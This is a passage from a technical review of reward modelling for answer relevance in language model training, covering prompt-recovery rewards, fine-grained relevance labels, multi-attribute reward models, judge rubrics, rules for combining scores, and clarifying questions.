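The sign is correct even though the loss is smaller when the chosen response has the higher error. The decoder stays fixed, so training can reduce the loss only by changing the rewards. If the chosen response has the lower error, its reward must lead by 3.5 points to bring the loss down to 0.08. If it has the higher error, a lead of 1.5 points is enough. The reward model therefore learns to give larger leads to responses from which the decoder can recover the prompt.

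The same result follows from the formula. The sum r + k × s now takes the place that r alone has in the ordinary loss, so with ideal training it would end up equal to the ordinary reward. This gives

new reward = ordinary reward − k × s.

A response with a high recovery error loses reward. Once training is over, the reward model works without the decoder.

Lu and colleagues set k to 64,000 for their nine-billion-parameter model because the errors of chosen and rejected responses are very close. A difference in error of only 0.0001 then changes the value inside σ by 6.4. With a reward gap of 1.5, that difference makes the strength of the adjustment about 0.99 if the chosen response has the lower error, and less than 0.001 if it has the higher one. The new term therefore makes training mostly ignore many pairs in which the chosen response has a slightly higher error.

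### What the decoder can detect

To test the decoder, Lu and colleagues had a language model rewrite 300 chosen responses to be longer or more flattering without changing their facts. The original had a lower recovery error than the rewrite 87.7% of the time. This figure was 79.3% when the decoder was trained on one response per prompt instead of several, and 83.3% when it was trained on four times as many prompts with one response each. Several responses to the same prompt were therefore more useful than the same number of responses to different prompts.

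This is good evidence that padding and flattery raise the recovery error, but not direct evidence about off-topic answers, because the original and the rewrite both answered the question. In the paper's example, both versions correctly explain that tacos come from Mexico, and their errors are 0.7713 and 0.7767.

The researchers also compared the errors of the chosen and rejected responses in each pair. The chosen response had the lower error in only 48.7% of the 300 pairs, about the rate expected by chance. The margin of error is about six percentage points.

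Lu and colleagues see this as a strength, because a decoder that had simply learned people's preferences would add no information beyond the preference pairs. The result also makes sense if, as the earlier sections suggest, both responses in most pairs address the prompt about equally well, since a measure of relevance would then score them similarly.

But a result near chance can't show that the decoder measures relevance. A decoder that detected only padding would also score near chance if padding were equally common in chosen and rejected responses. Comparing good responses with near-misses would show whether the decoder measures relevance, but the paper does not report this test for the decoder. The closest evidence is the drift test described earlier, in which the modified reward models preferred the on-topic version more often than the ordinary ones did.

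### Results on RewardBench

The table compares Lu and colleagues' reward models with ordinary ones and with their own reproduction of the shuffling method from the previous section. The overall figure weights every pair equally.

| Model and training | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion, ordinary | 96.37% | 63.37% | 89.73% | 82.88% | 83.22% |
| 9 billion, recovery error | 94.69% | 68.86% | 88.24% | 89.87% | 86.83% |
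| 9 billion, shuffled answers | 97.21% | 67.98% | 80.95% | 91.40% | 85.93% |
| 2 billion, ordinary | 97.77% | 54.82% | 83.24% | 66.18% | 72.46% |
| 2 billion, recovery error | 96.93% | 58.99% | 79.05% | 71.56% | 74.54% |
| 2 billion, shuffled answers | 96.37% | 57.24% | 68.92% | 79.52% | 75.51% |

Recovery error improved accuracy on Chat-Hard at both model sizes, by 5.5 and 4.2 percentage points. At nine billion parameters, that is about 25 more correct pairs out of 456. Near-misses make up about half of this category, but the paper does not report them separately. The larger gains were in reasoning, where few of the bad answers are likely to be off-topic. Much of the overall improvement therefore probably has another cause, such as less reliance on length.

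The researchers also chose k by its results on RewardBench, so the gains would probably be somewhat smaller on new data. The comparison with shuffled answers is not quite fair either, because the shuffling method was designed for a pairwise model that can predict ties, and Lu and colleagues had to adapt it to a model that scores each response separately.

Selecting responses with the modified reward model helped only a little. When the ordinary and modified nine-billion-parameter models each chose the best of eight responses, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 41.0% for both. Corrected for length, the win rates were 48.3% for the ordinary model and 49.9% for the modified one.

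### False answers and short answers

"Water it once a month" would kill the basil, but the question is as easy to recover from it as from good advice. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and rely on the preference pairs for accuracy. Wang and colleagues point out that some errors change the model's guess. If a response names the panda as the animal that symbolises the United States, the model may guess that the user asked about China. FLIP's score of 27.9% on factuality suggests that most errors are less revealing.

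Mathematics gives a clearer test because every answer is right or wrong. *CCQA* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) has small language models write five solutions to each problem. It keeps the majority answer if there is one. Otherwise, another small model writes a question from each solution, and *CCQA* chooses the solution whose question is most similar to the original.

On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, this method changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +3.5 percentage points compared with always taking the most common answer. The effect was small partly because the method could help on only about 36% of the problems. It can also catch only certain mistakes. If a solution multiplies 15 pens by £3 when the question says 12, the recovered question will be wrong, which exposes the mistake. But the method will miss an arithmetic error such as 12 × 3 = 38, because the correct question can still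 be recovered from the setup.

Short answers cause the opposite problem, because it can be impossible to recover the question from a correct answer. "Every two or three days" could be about watering basil, washing hair or charging a phone. Wang and colleagues left one-word answers out of their tests. They argue that very short answers rarely need a reward model, since a program can compare them with a known correct answer. FLIP's lead over the judges was largest when all the responses were long.

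That works for "What is the capital of Italy?", but many open questions also have short, adequate answers. This is a problem because the plain answer is often shorter than the polished near-miss. In the fertiliser example, the near-miss names the plant, the pot and the windowsill, so the model can recover more of the prompt's words from it.

One possible remedy is to give the model a list of similar prompts and ask which one the response answers. If the list contains questions about watering, feeding and light, the plain answer about dry soil clearly matches the one about watering. The model no longer has to guess details such as the basil or the windowsill, because every prompt on the list mentions them. The developer would need to write good near-miss prompts, and the method would still need testing.

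### Refusals

Prompt recovery gives the wrong ranking when the right response is a refusal. Suppose a user asks how to pick the lock on a neighbour's door. "I can't help with that" would suit any dangerous request, so it reveals little about this one. Step-by-step instructions would make the question obvious, so they would score much higher.

The safety results of Lu and colleagues are consistent with this. Accuracy on safety fell from 89.73% to 88.24% in the nine-billion-parameter model and from 83.24% to 79.05% in the two-billion-parameter model. In the smaller model, it fell further with each increase in k, to 77.43% at the highest setting.

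These losses occurred despite a safeguard. If the chosen response's recovery error exceeds the rejected response's by more than 0.005, training still uses the pair but leaves out the new term. This is likely to happen when annotators preferred a refusal to a harmful answer. About 7% of the training pairs crossed the threshold.

Without the safeguard, these pairs would have almost no effect on training. In the two-billion-parameter model, k is 32,000, so a difference in error of 0.006 adds 192 to the value inside σ. The loss is then close to zero whatever rewards the model gives, so training does almost nothing to teach it that the refusal is better. Pairs just below the threshold still have this problem, which may explain why the safeguard prevents only part of the drop in performance.

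The researchers tried several thresholds with the smaller model:

| Threshold | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.97% | 73.94% |
| 0.005 | 79.05% | 74.54% |
| 0.01 | 77.57% | 73.13% |
| 1.0 | 65.68% | 66.83% |

Under Lu and colleagues' formula, a threshold of 0 removes the new term from every pair in which the chosen response has the higher error, although they describe this setting as having no safeguard. A threshold of 1.0 is closer to no safeguard, because differences that large must be very rare. If so, the unrestricted term would lower safety accuracy by almost 18 percentage points, and the threshold of 0.005 prevents about three-quarters of that loss.

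Wang and colleagues left the safety items of RewardBench 2 out of their tests for the same reason. They suggest reversing the reward for dangerous requests, so that a response scores lower the more easily the model can guess the prompt from it. But then, as a reply to the question about the lock, advice about watering basil would score higher than a refusal that mentions the neighbour's lock and suggests calling a locksmith if the neighbour is locked out, because that refusal reveals the question. It is safer for a developer to decide first whether the policy should answer a prompt, and to use prompt recovery only when it should.

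## Giving relevance a score of its own

A developer can also have people label relevance directly and train a model to predict those labels. This produces a separate relevance score that the developer can inspect, test and weight. The developer needs to define relevance clearly for the labellers and set a rule for combining the score with everything else that matters.

### Marking the irrelevant parts of an answer

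Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had people mark which parts of an answer were at fault and how. The answers came from a small language model, T5-large, which received a factual question and some Wikipedia passages. For about 2,850 training questions, 15 selected workers checked one answer each for three categories of fault:

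- irrelevant, repeated or incoherent text, which the researchers later recorded for each part of a sentence between commas or semicolons;
- false or unverifiable facts, recorded for each sentence;
- missing information, recorded for the whole answer.

Workers first judged whether a passage was irrelevant, without considering whether it was true. If they marked it as irrelevant, they did not check its facts. This separates relevance from correctness, so a true statement about the wrong subject still counts as a fault.

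Under a fairly strict definition, text was irrelevant if it was neither an answer nor background that a human-written reference answer also included. For 83% of sentence parts, two workers agreed on whether the first category of fault was present. About half of the parts in the training data had such a fault, so random marking would have given about 50% agreement. Incoherence accounted for only about 1% of the marked errors, but this first category still mixes irrelevance with repetition.

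Wu and colleagues then trained a separate reward model for each category. The relevance model takes the question and the answer as input, without the passages, and gives each part of a sentence +1 if it predicts no fault and −1 if it predicts one. It was right 69.6% of the time. It rarely rejected a direct answer, and the 20 mistakes the researchers read all concerned background information.

### What happened when the weight changed

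During reinforcement learning, the policy received a weighted sum of the three rewards. Leaving out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the default formula was

reward = 0.3 × relevance + 0.5 × factuality + 0.3 × completeness.

Relevance here is the number of sentence parts that pass minus the number that fail, and factuality is the same difference for whole sentences.

The researchers also trained a policy with an ordinary reward model based on the same workers' overall preferences. Human raters found that this policy made fewer factual errors than the starting model but more errors of irrelevance, repetition and incoherence. The policy trained with separate rewards made fewer errors of both kinds than either the starting model or the policy trained on overall preferences. This is the clearest evidence so far that training on overall preferences can make a policy's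 answers stray further from the question while improving them in other ways.

The gain in relevance was small, however. The relevance model passed 51.3% of sentence parts both before training and after training with separate rewards, compared with 48.2% after ordinary preference training, so the separate score seems mainly to have prevented a decline. When raters compared 200 pairs of answers overall, they preferred the policy with separate rewards in 61 pairs (30.5%) and the other policy in 49 (24.5%), a difference that chance could easily produce.

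Changing the weight on relevance had a much larger effect. The other two weights stayed the same.

| Weight on relevance | Sentence parts passed as relevant | Sentences passed as factual | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 | 110 |

A higher weight on relevance made the answers shorter and more direct, but also less complete and less accurate. Wu and colleagues suggest that the policy copied less from the passages, so it left out useful background and made more mistakes. The scores come from the same reward models used to train the policy, so they may overstate how much the answers changed. The researchers also read 30 examples, and 24 followed the pattern in the table.

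Removing the relevance model had an even bigger effect. On a separate set of questions, the share of sentence parts judged relevant fell from 51.6% to 24.9%, and the average answer length rose from 102 to 179. When asked how much it cost to raise the cruise ship Costa Concordia, the resulting policy described the grounding, the salvage operation and the tow to Genoa, and gave the total cost of the disaster twice.

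The formula can reward padding. A true but irrelevant sentence with no comma or semicolon loses 0.3 for relevance and gains 0.5 for factuality, so adding it raises the total reward by 0.2. If a comma divides the sentence into two irrelevant parts, it loses 0.6 for relevance and the total falls by 0.1. A developer who adds up separate scores therefore has to check whether an off-topic sentence can gain more from the other scores than it loses on relevance.

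### Reward models with several attributes

Some general-purpose reward models also predict several ratings. A well-known example is ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, which still preferred about a third of the polished near-misses from a dataset. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained it to predict 19 attributes from eight datasets. The attributes include helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, honesty, safety and several qualities of computer code. None of the 19 is relevance. The closest, helpfulness and instruction-following, also depend on other qualities, such as accuracy or obeying an exact constraint.

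A second small network reads the prompt and decides how much each attribute should count. For a prompt that might lead to a dangerous answer, for example, safety can receive more weight. The final score is

score = sum of [ weight for this prompt × ( attribute − correction × verbosity ) ].

Most of the attributes were strongly correlated with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues chose a correction for each one that brought the correlation to zero across a reference dataset. This removes a general preference for long answers, though the model may still favour them on particular kinds of prompt.

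The weights depend only on the prompt, so they cannot shift towards relevance when a response is off-topic. They are also never negative and add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average in which a high rating on one attribute can make up for a low rating on another.

Even so, ArmoRM scored 76.8% on Chat-Hard, compared with 65.1% for the ordinary reward model it was built from. The researchers froze that model's language-processing layers and trained only the new output layers, using ratings and further preference pairs. The original model's internal state must therefore already have contained information about these harder pairs that its score did not use well. A developer with good relevance labels could probably add a relevance output to an existing reward model in the same way, with fairly little compute.

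*ShopX* (2026) describes a newer system, a language model that recommends products on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. One of its rewards combines six scores. The score with the largest weight, 0.35, is close to relevance and measures whether the products meet the needs in the user's request. Another 0.30 goes to whether the stated reasons for a recommendation match the products and the request, and only 0.05 goes to text quality.

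If the products did not fit the request but every other score were perfect, the total would still be 0.65 out of 1. In practice, several other scores would fall too, because unsuitable products are unlikely to match the reference products and no honest explanation could show that they suit the user. If those scores also fell to zero, the total would be 0.15, all of it from attractive products and good writing. Overlapping criteria can therefore penalise irrelevant answers more than the relevance weight alone would.

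### Checking what a component measures

A reward model's "relevance" score may measure something else. In ordinary data, answers that are good in one way tend to be good in others, so a component could predict relevance labels quite well by recognising detailed or confident writing. ArmoRM's scores correlate with verbosity, which shows how easily this can happen.

Testing a component on ordinary preference pairs is not enough to show whether it measures relevance. A relevance score may fail to predict which answer people chose because they chose for other reasons, or it may succeed because it measures a quality that usually accompanies relevance. Mislabelling is another risk. A model such as ArmoRM outputs a list of 19 numbers, and an auditor who attaches the wrong name to one of them will draw conclusions about an attribute that the model never learned.

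The swapped basil answers provide a better test. When the prompt changes, the answers' relevance ranking should reverse, while their fluency scores should stay the same. If the developer then polishes each answer without changing what it covers, its fluency score should rise and its relevance score should stay the same. A component that fails either check should not be labelled "relevance" or "fluency".

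### Relevance in a judge's instructions

With an LLM judge, a developer can add a relevance criterion without training anything. Many judging prompts mention relevance only in passing. For example, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) includes a prompt that lists relevance among seven qualities, including depth and creativity, and has the judge give a single score from 1 to 9. That score doesn't show how much an answer lost for being off-topic.

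A judging prompt in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) rates relevance on its own four-level scale. An answer can be highly relevant, generally relevant with some unnecessary information, partially relevant with a lot of off-topic material, or completely irrelevant. These levels separate padded answers from those that stray off topic quite well. Answers that stay on topic but miss the question are harder to place because the scale refers to the topic. If a user asks how often to water basil, a judge might rate advice about light highly because it is still about growing basil. It would be safer to score whether the answer supplies what the user requested.

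Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, put relevance first. In their method, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, scores them itself, and then trains on the best and worst. The score is the sum of up to five points:

| Point | Condition, in brief | Plain watering answer | Polished answer about light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives some information related to the question | Yes | Yes |
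| 2 | Addresses a substantial part of the question | Yes | No |
| 3 | Usefully answers the basic elements of the question | Yes | No |
| 4 | Answers directly and comprehensively, and is well organised | No | No |
| 5 | Is expertly tailored to the question, with nothing extraneous | No | No |

The last two columns show how a careful judge might apply the conditions to the basil answers. The first point sets a very low standard, which the light answer meets. The later points distinguish the two answers better because those points also refer to the user's question.

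However, no rule makes a later point depend on an earlier one, so a careless judge could deny an off-topic answer the first point and still award it others for clear, expert writing. The judge gives only a short justification and a total, so a developer cannot reliably tell which points an answer received. Asking for five separate yes-or-no verdicts would solve this, and the developer's program could then ignore points 4 and 5 unless the answer had earned the first three.

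Over three rounds, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. This shows that the scores were useful for training, but not that the relevance criterion contributed. The approach may also eventually stop producing informative pairs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found that the difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses shrank to about a ninth over four rounds. If both responses are on topic by then, even a perfect relevance criterion would score them about the same.

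### Whether written criteria reduce the influence of style

In the 2023 LLMBar experiments, GPT-4 was much better at rejecting polished responses that didn't follow the instruction when it was told to consider first whether a response had carried it out. More recently, Yue and colleagues had language models write a list of criteria for each prompt and gave the list to a judge. The table compares accuracy with and without these lists. Chat-Hard comes from the original RewardBench, and the other two tests are from RewardBench 2.

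| Judge | Source of criteria | Chat-Hard | Focus | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 61.4% | 74.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.9% | 76.8% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 64.6% | 74.4% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71.4% | 77.4% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Rubric-ARM-8B, a model trained to write criteria | 72.9% | 77.7% | 47.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | None | 80.1% | 88.6% | 69.1% |
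| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Itself | 82.0% | 87.4% | 65.0% |

All the judges improved on Chat-Hard, and the small ones improved by 7 to 9 percentage points. Gains on Focus were smaller, and the strongest judge did slightly worse there. Many of the wrong answers in Chat-Hard, unlike those in Focus, are deliberately more attractive than the right ones. The results are consistent with the idea that criteria mainly help weak judges resist attractive writing.

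Factuality fell in every comparison, probably because a list of criteria written from the prompt alone cannot show which claims in the responses need checking. When Yue and colleagues had a language model classify failed judgements, the most common causes were missing criteria (34%) and criteria that were misaligned or too rigid (24%).

The experiment supports a separate relevance score only indirectly. The judges still gave one overall verdict, the lists covered more than relevance, and nobody varied style while keeping relevance fixed. In a direct test, the same judge would rate plain and polished versions of the same answers, once with a single overall score and once with separate scores. Style would matter less with separate scores if polishing an answer left its relevance score unchanged.

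### Combining the scores

Separate scores are of little use if the developer combines them badly. Suppose a judge rates style, detail and relevance out of 10. A plain, relevant answer gets 5, 5 and 9, while a polished, off-topic answer gets 9, 9 and 1. Both average 6.3, so a reward based on the average wouldn't favour the relevant answer, even though the judge correctly identified the other as off-topic.

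Giving relevance more weight breaks the tie, but the weight required depends on how badly the answer misses the question:

minimum weight on relevance = lead in polish / (lead in polish + lead in relevance).

The off-topic answer leads by 4 points on style and detail and trails by 8 on relevance, so the weight on relevance has to exceed 4/12, or one third, for the relevant answer to win. If the polished answer comes closer to the question and scores 5 on relevance, it trails by only 4 points, and the weight has to exceed one half.

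Another option is to multiply the average of the style and detail scores by the relevance score divided by ten. The off-topic answer then gets 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 and the plain one gets 5 × 0.9 = 4.5. A third option is to cap the total when relevance is low. The table compares these rules.

| Rule | Plain, relevant (5, 5, 9) | Polished, off-topic (9, 9, 1) | Polished near-miss (9, 9, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
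| Simple average | 6.3 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Two-thirds of the weight on relevance | 7.7 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| Multiplying by relevance | 4.5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Average, capped at 4 if relevance is 3 or less | 6.3 | 4.0 | 7.7 |

Only the heavy weight puts the plain answer ahead of both polished ones. Multiplying puts it well ahead of the completely off-topic answer but only ties it with the near-miss, because the near-miss has 1.8 times the polish and the plain answer has 1.8 times the relevance. The cap has no effect on the near-miss. How the judge rates near-misses therefore matters as much as the choice of rule. If an answer about light could score no more than 2 for relevance, every rule except the simple average would rank the plain answer first.

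Multiplying a reward by a relevance score also only works if the reward has a meaningful zero, which an ordinary reward model's output does not. If two answers both have a reward of −2, multiplying by relevance scores of 0.1 and 0.9 gives −0.2 and −1.8, so the off-topic answer scores higher. A developer using an ordinary reward model has to convert its rewards to a positive scale first, or subtract a penalty for low relevance instead.

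In *ShopX*, a judge scores general responses from 0 to 10 on how well they match a reference answer. A response that starts with relevant content but continues with long off-topic text can score no higher than 4. The same limit applies to obvious repetition of a template, while responses that break off before the end can score no higher than 5. The judge is also told that fluent writing cannot make up for factual errors or missing information.

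The cap directly addresses drift. A response that partly matches the reference but has clear omissions gets 5 or 6, so an incomplete answer that stays on topic outranks a long one that goes off topic. The same cap applies to a response that fully answers the question before going off topic, so it doesn't separate drift from heavy padding. That may be acceptable when the aim is to stop a policy from rambling.

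This judge receives only the response and the reference answer, not the user's question. It will miss an off-topic response if the reference is off-topic in the same way. Because most open questions have several good answers, it may also penalise a relevant response that takes a different approach from the reference. A developer who copies the rule should add the user's prompt to the judge's input.

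### What a wrong relevance score costs

Caps and multiplication give the relevance score more influence, so errors in it matter more. Suppose an excellent answer deserves 9 on all three scales, but the judge wrongly gives it 3 for relevance. With a simple average it scores 7.0 and still beats the plain answer, which scores 6.3. Multiplication lowers it to 2.7 and the cap lowers it to 4.0, so it loses to the plain answer under either method.

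If the judge makes the opposite mistake and gives the polished off-topic answer 6 for relevance, that answer beats the plain one under every rule except the heavy weight on relevance. It scores 8.0 with the average or the cap and 5.4 with multiplication. With two-thirds of the weight on relevance, it scores 7.0 and loses narrowly to the plain answer, which scores 7.7.

Wu and colleagues' relevance model was wrong about 30% of the time, which is too often for a strict rule. If its errors are independent and equally common for good and bad sentence parts, a rule that caps an answer for one flagged part would wrongly cap 83% of fully relevant five-part answers. Requiring at least three flagged parts would reduce that to 16%. The real risk for a direct answer is probably lower, because most of the model's errors concerned background information.

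False alarms also outnumber correct flags when off-topic answers are rare. If one response in 16 is off-topic and the relevance score is right 90% of the time, then out of every 16 responses it will flag, on average, 0.9 off-topic ones and 1.5 good ones. This does little harm in best-of-N, because more than 13 good responses remain. In RLHF, the policy learns from every false alarm, and may stop including explanations and warnings that the relevance score tends to flag.

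A less abrupt rule reduces these problems. To score its product recommendations, *ShopX* averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, instead of taking only the rating the judge writes. If 2 and 3 each have a probability of one half, the score is 2.5. A developer could similarly lower the limit gradually as relevance falls, and have people read a sample of the answers that hit it.

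For most uses, it seems best to give relevance more than half the weight and cap scores only for answers that are plainly off-topic. Multiplying by the relevance score makes sense only after that score has passed the swapped-prompt test.

### Clarifying questions

A strict relevance score would penalise some good responses because they do not answer the question as asked. Clarifying questions are the most common case. If a user asks "How often should I water my plant?", the best reply may be "Which plant is it?", since a cactus needs water much less often than basil.

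Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that ordinary preference data discourages clarifying questions. Annotators see only the next message, so they may prefer a complete answer that guesses what the user meant over a question whose value appears only later. The researchers propose this to explain why language models rarely ask such questions, but they did not measure how human raters treat them.

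They instead judge a clarifying question by the final answers it leads to. Several people answer the question according to what they meant, the model replies to each, and each person checks whether the final answer is the one they wanted. Suppose five users ask an ambiguous question about football, three meaning one sport and two meaning the other. A direct answer can satisfy at most three. A clarifying question that leads to the right answer for four of them wins, but if it also satisfies only three, the direct answer wins because ties go to the reply that needs fewer messages. When everyone means the same thing and the direct answer is correct, a clarifying question can't win.

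Zhang and colleagues tried this with three language models of seven to eight billion parameters. Their method matched the answers users expected 4% to 5% better than training on ordinary single-message preferences did. It also made the models 3% more accurate at deciding when to ask a clarifying question. Language models played the users, so the experiments didn't test whether people would lose patience or fail to reply. The users' questions had answers of only a few words, so the benefit for open-ended requests is uncertain.

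The Chatbot Arena votes described earlier provide some indirect evidence about real people. Relevance predicted users' choices best when their intent was unclear or the prompt contained a mistake. People evidently care how a model handles such prompts, though the study did not look at clarifying questions separately.

### Corrected premises and unstated needs

An answer can be relevant even when it rejects a false assumption in the question. If a user asks how much salt to add to a basil plant's water, "None, because salt damages basil" is fully relevant because it settles what the user wanted to know, even though it gives no amount. An answer recommending half a teaspoon is also relevant, but it is wrong, so the correctness score should penalise it.

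A user may also reveal a need that the question does not quite express. The invented examples below could go into the instructions for raters or judges.

| Prompt | Response | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| How often should I water my plant? | "Which plant is it?" | High, because the advice depends on the reply |
| How often should I water a basil plant on my kitchen windowsill? | "What colour is the pot?" | Low, because the reply would not change the advice |
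| How much salt should I add to my basil's water? | "None. Salt damages basil, so use plain water." | High, because it corrects the assumption behind the question |
| My basil has yellow leaves and wet soil. How often should I water it? | "Wait until the top of the soil is dry. Yellow leaves in wet soil usually mean too much water." | High, because it answers the question and deals with the likely problem |
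| The same | "Yellow leaves can be a sign of too little light. Move the pot to a brighter window." | Low, because it replaces the question with a guess |

The relevance score should cover only needs that the prompt reveals. For *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote two answers to each of 2,830 questions, one that met a particular user's known wishes and one that deliberately avoided them. People then rated answers from 1 to 5, separately for relevance and for meeting those wishes. The answers that avoided the wishes averaged between 4.5 and 4.6 for relevance, but only about 1.5 for meeting the wishes.

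These pairs were difficult for reward models. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which was right on 98.4% of Focus items, chose the better answer only 67% to 72% of the time, depending on the subject. The best scorer, Gemini-3-Flash, reached 75.9%, although it had also written the answers. In the main test, all the scorers had to predict which answer the user would prefer without any information about that person.

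Ma and colleagues found that adding raw profiles of the user's history to the prompt made standard reward models less accurate, because these models had not learned to use such information. A developer who wants answers to suit individual users should therefore train and test a separate score for how well they do so.
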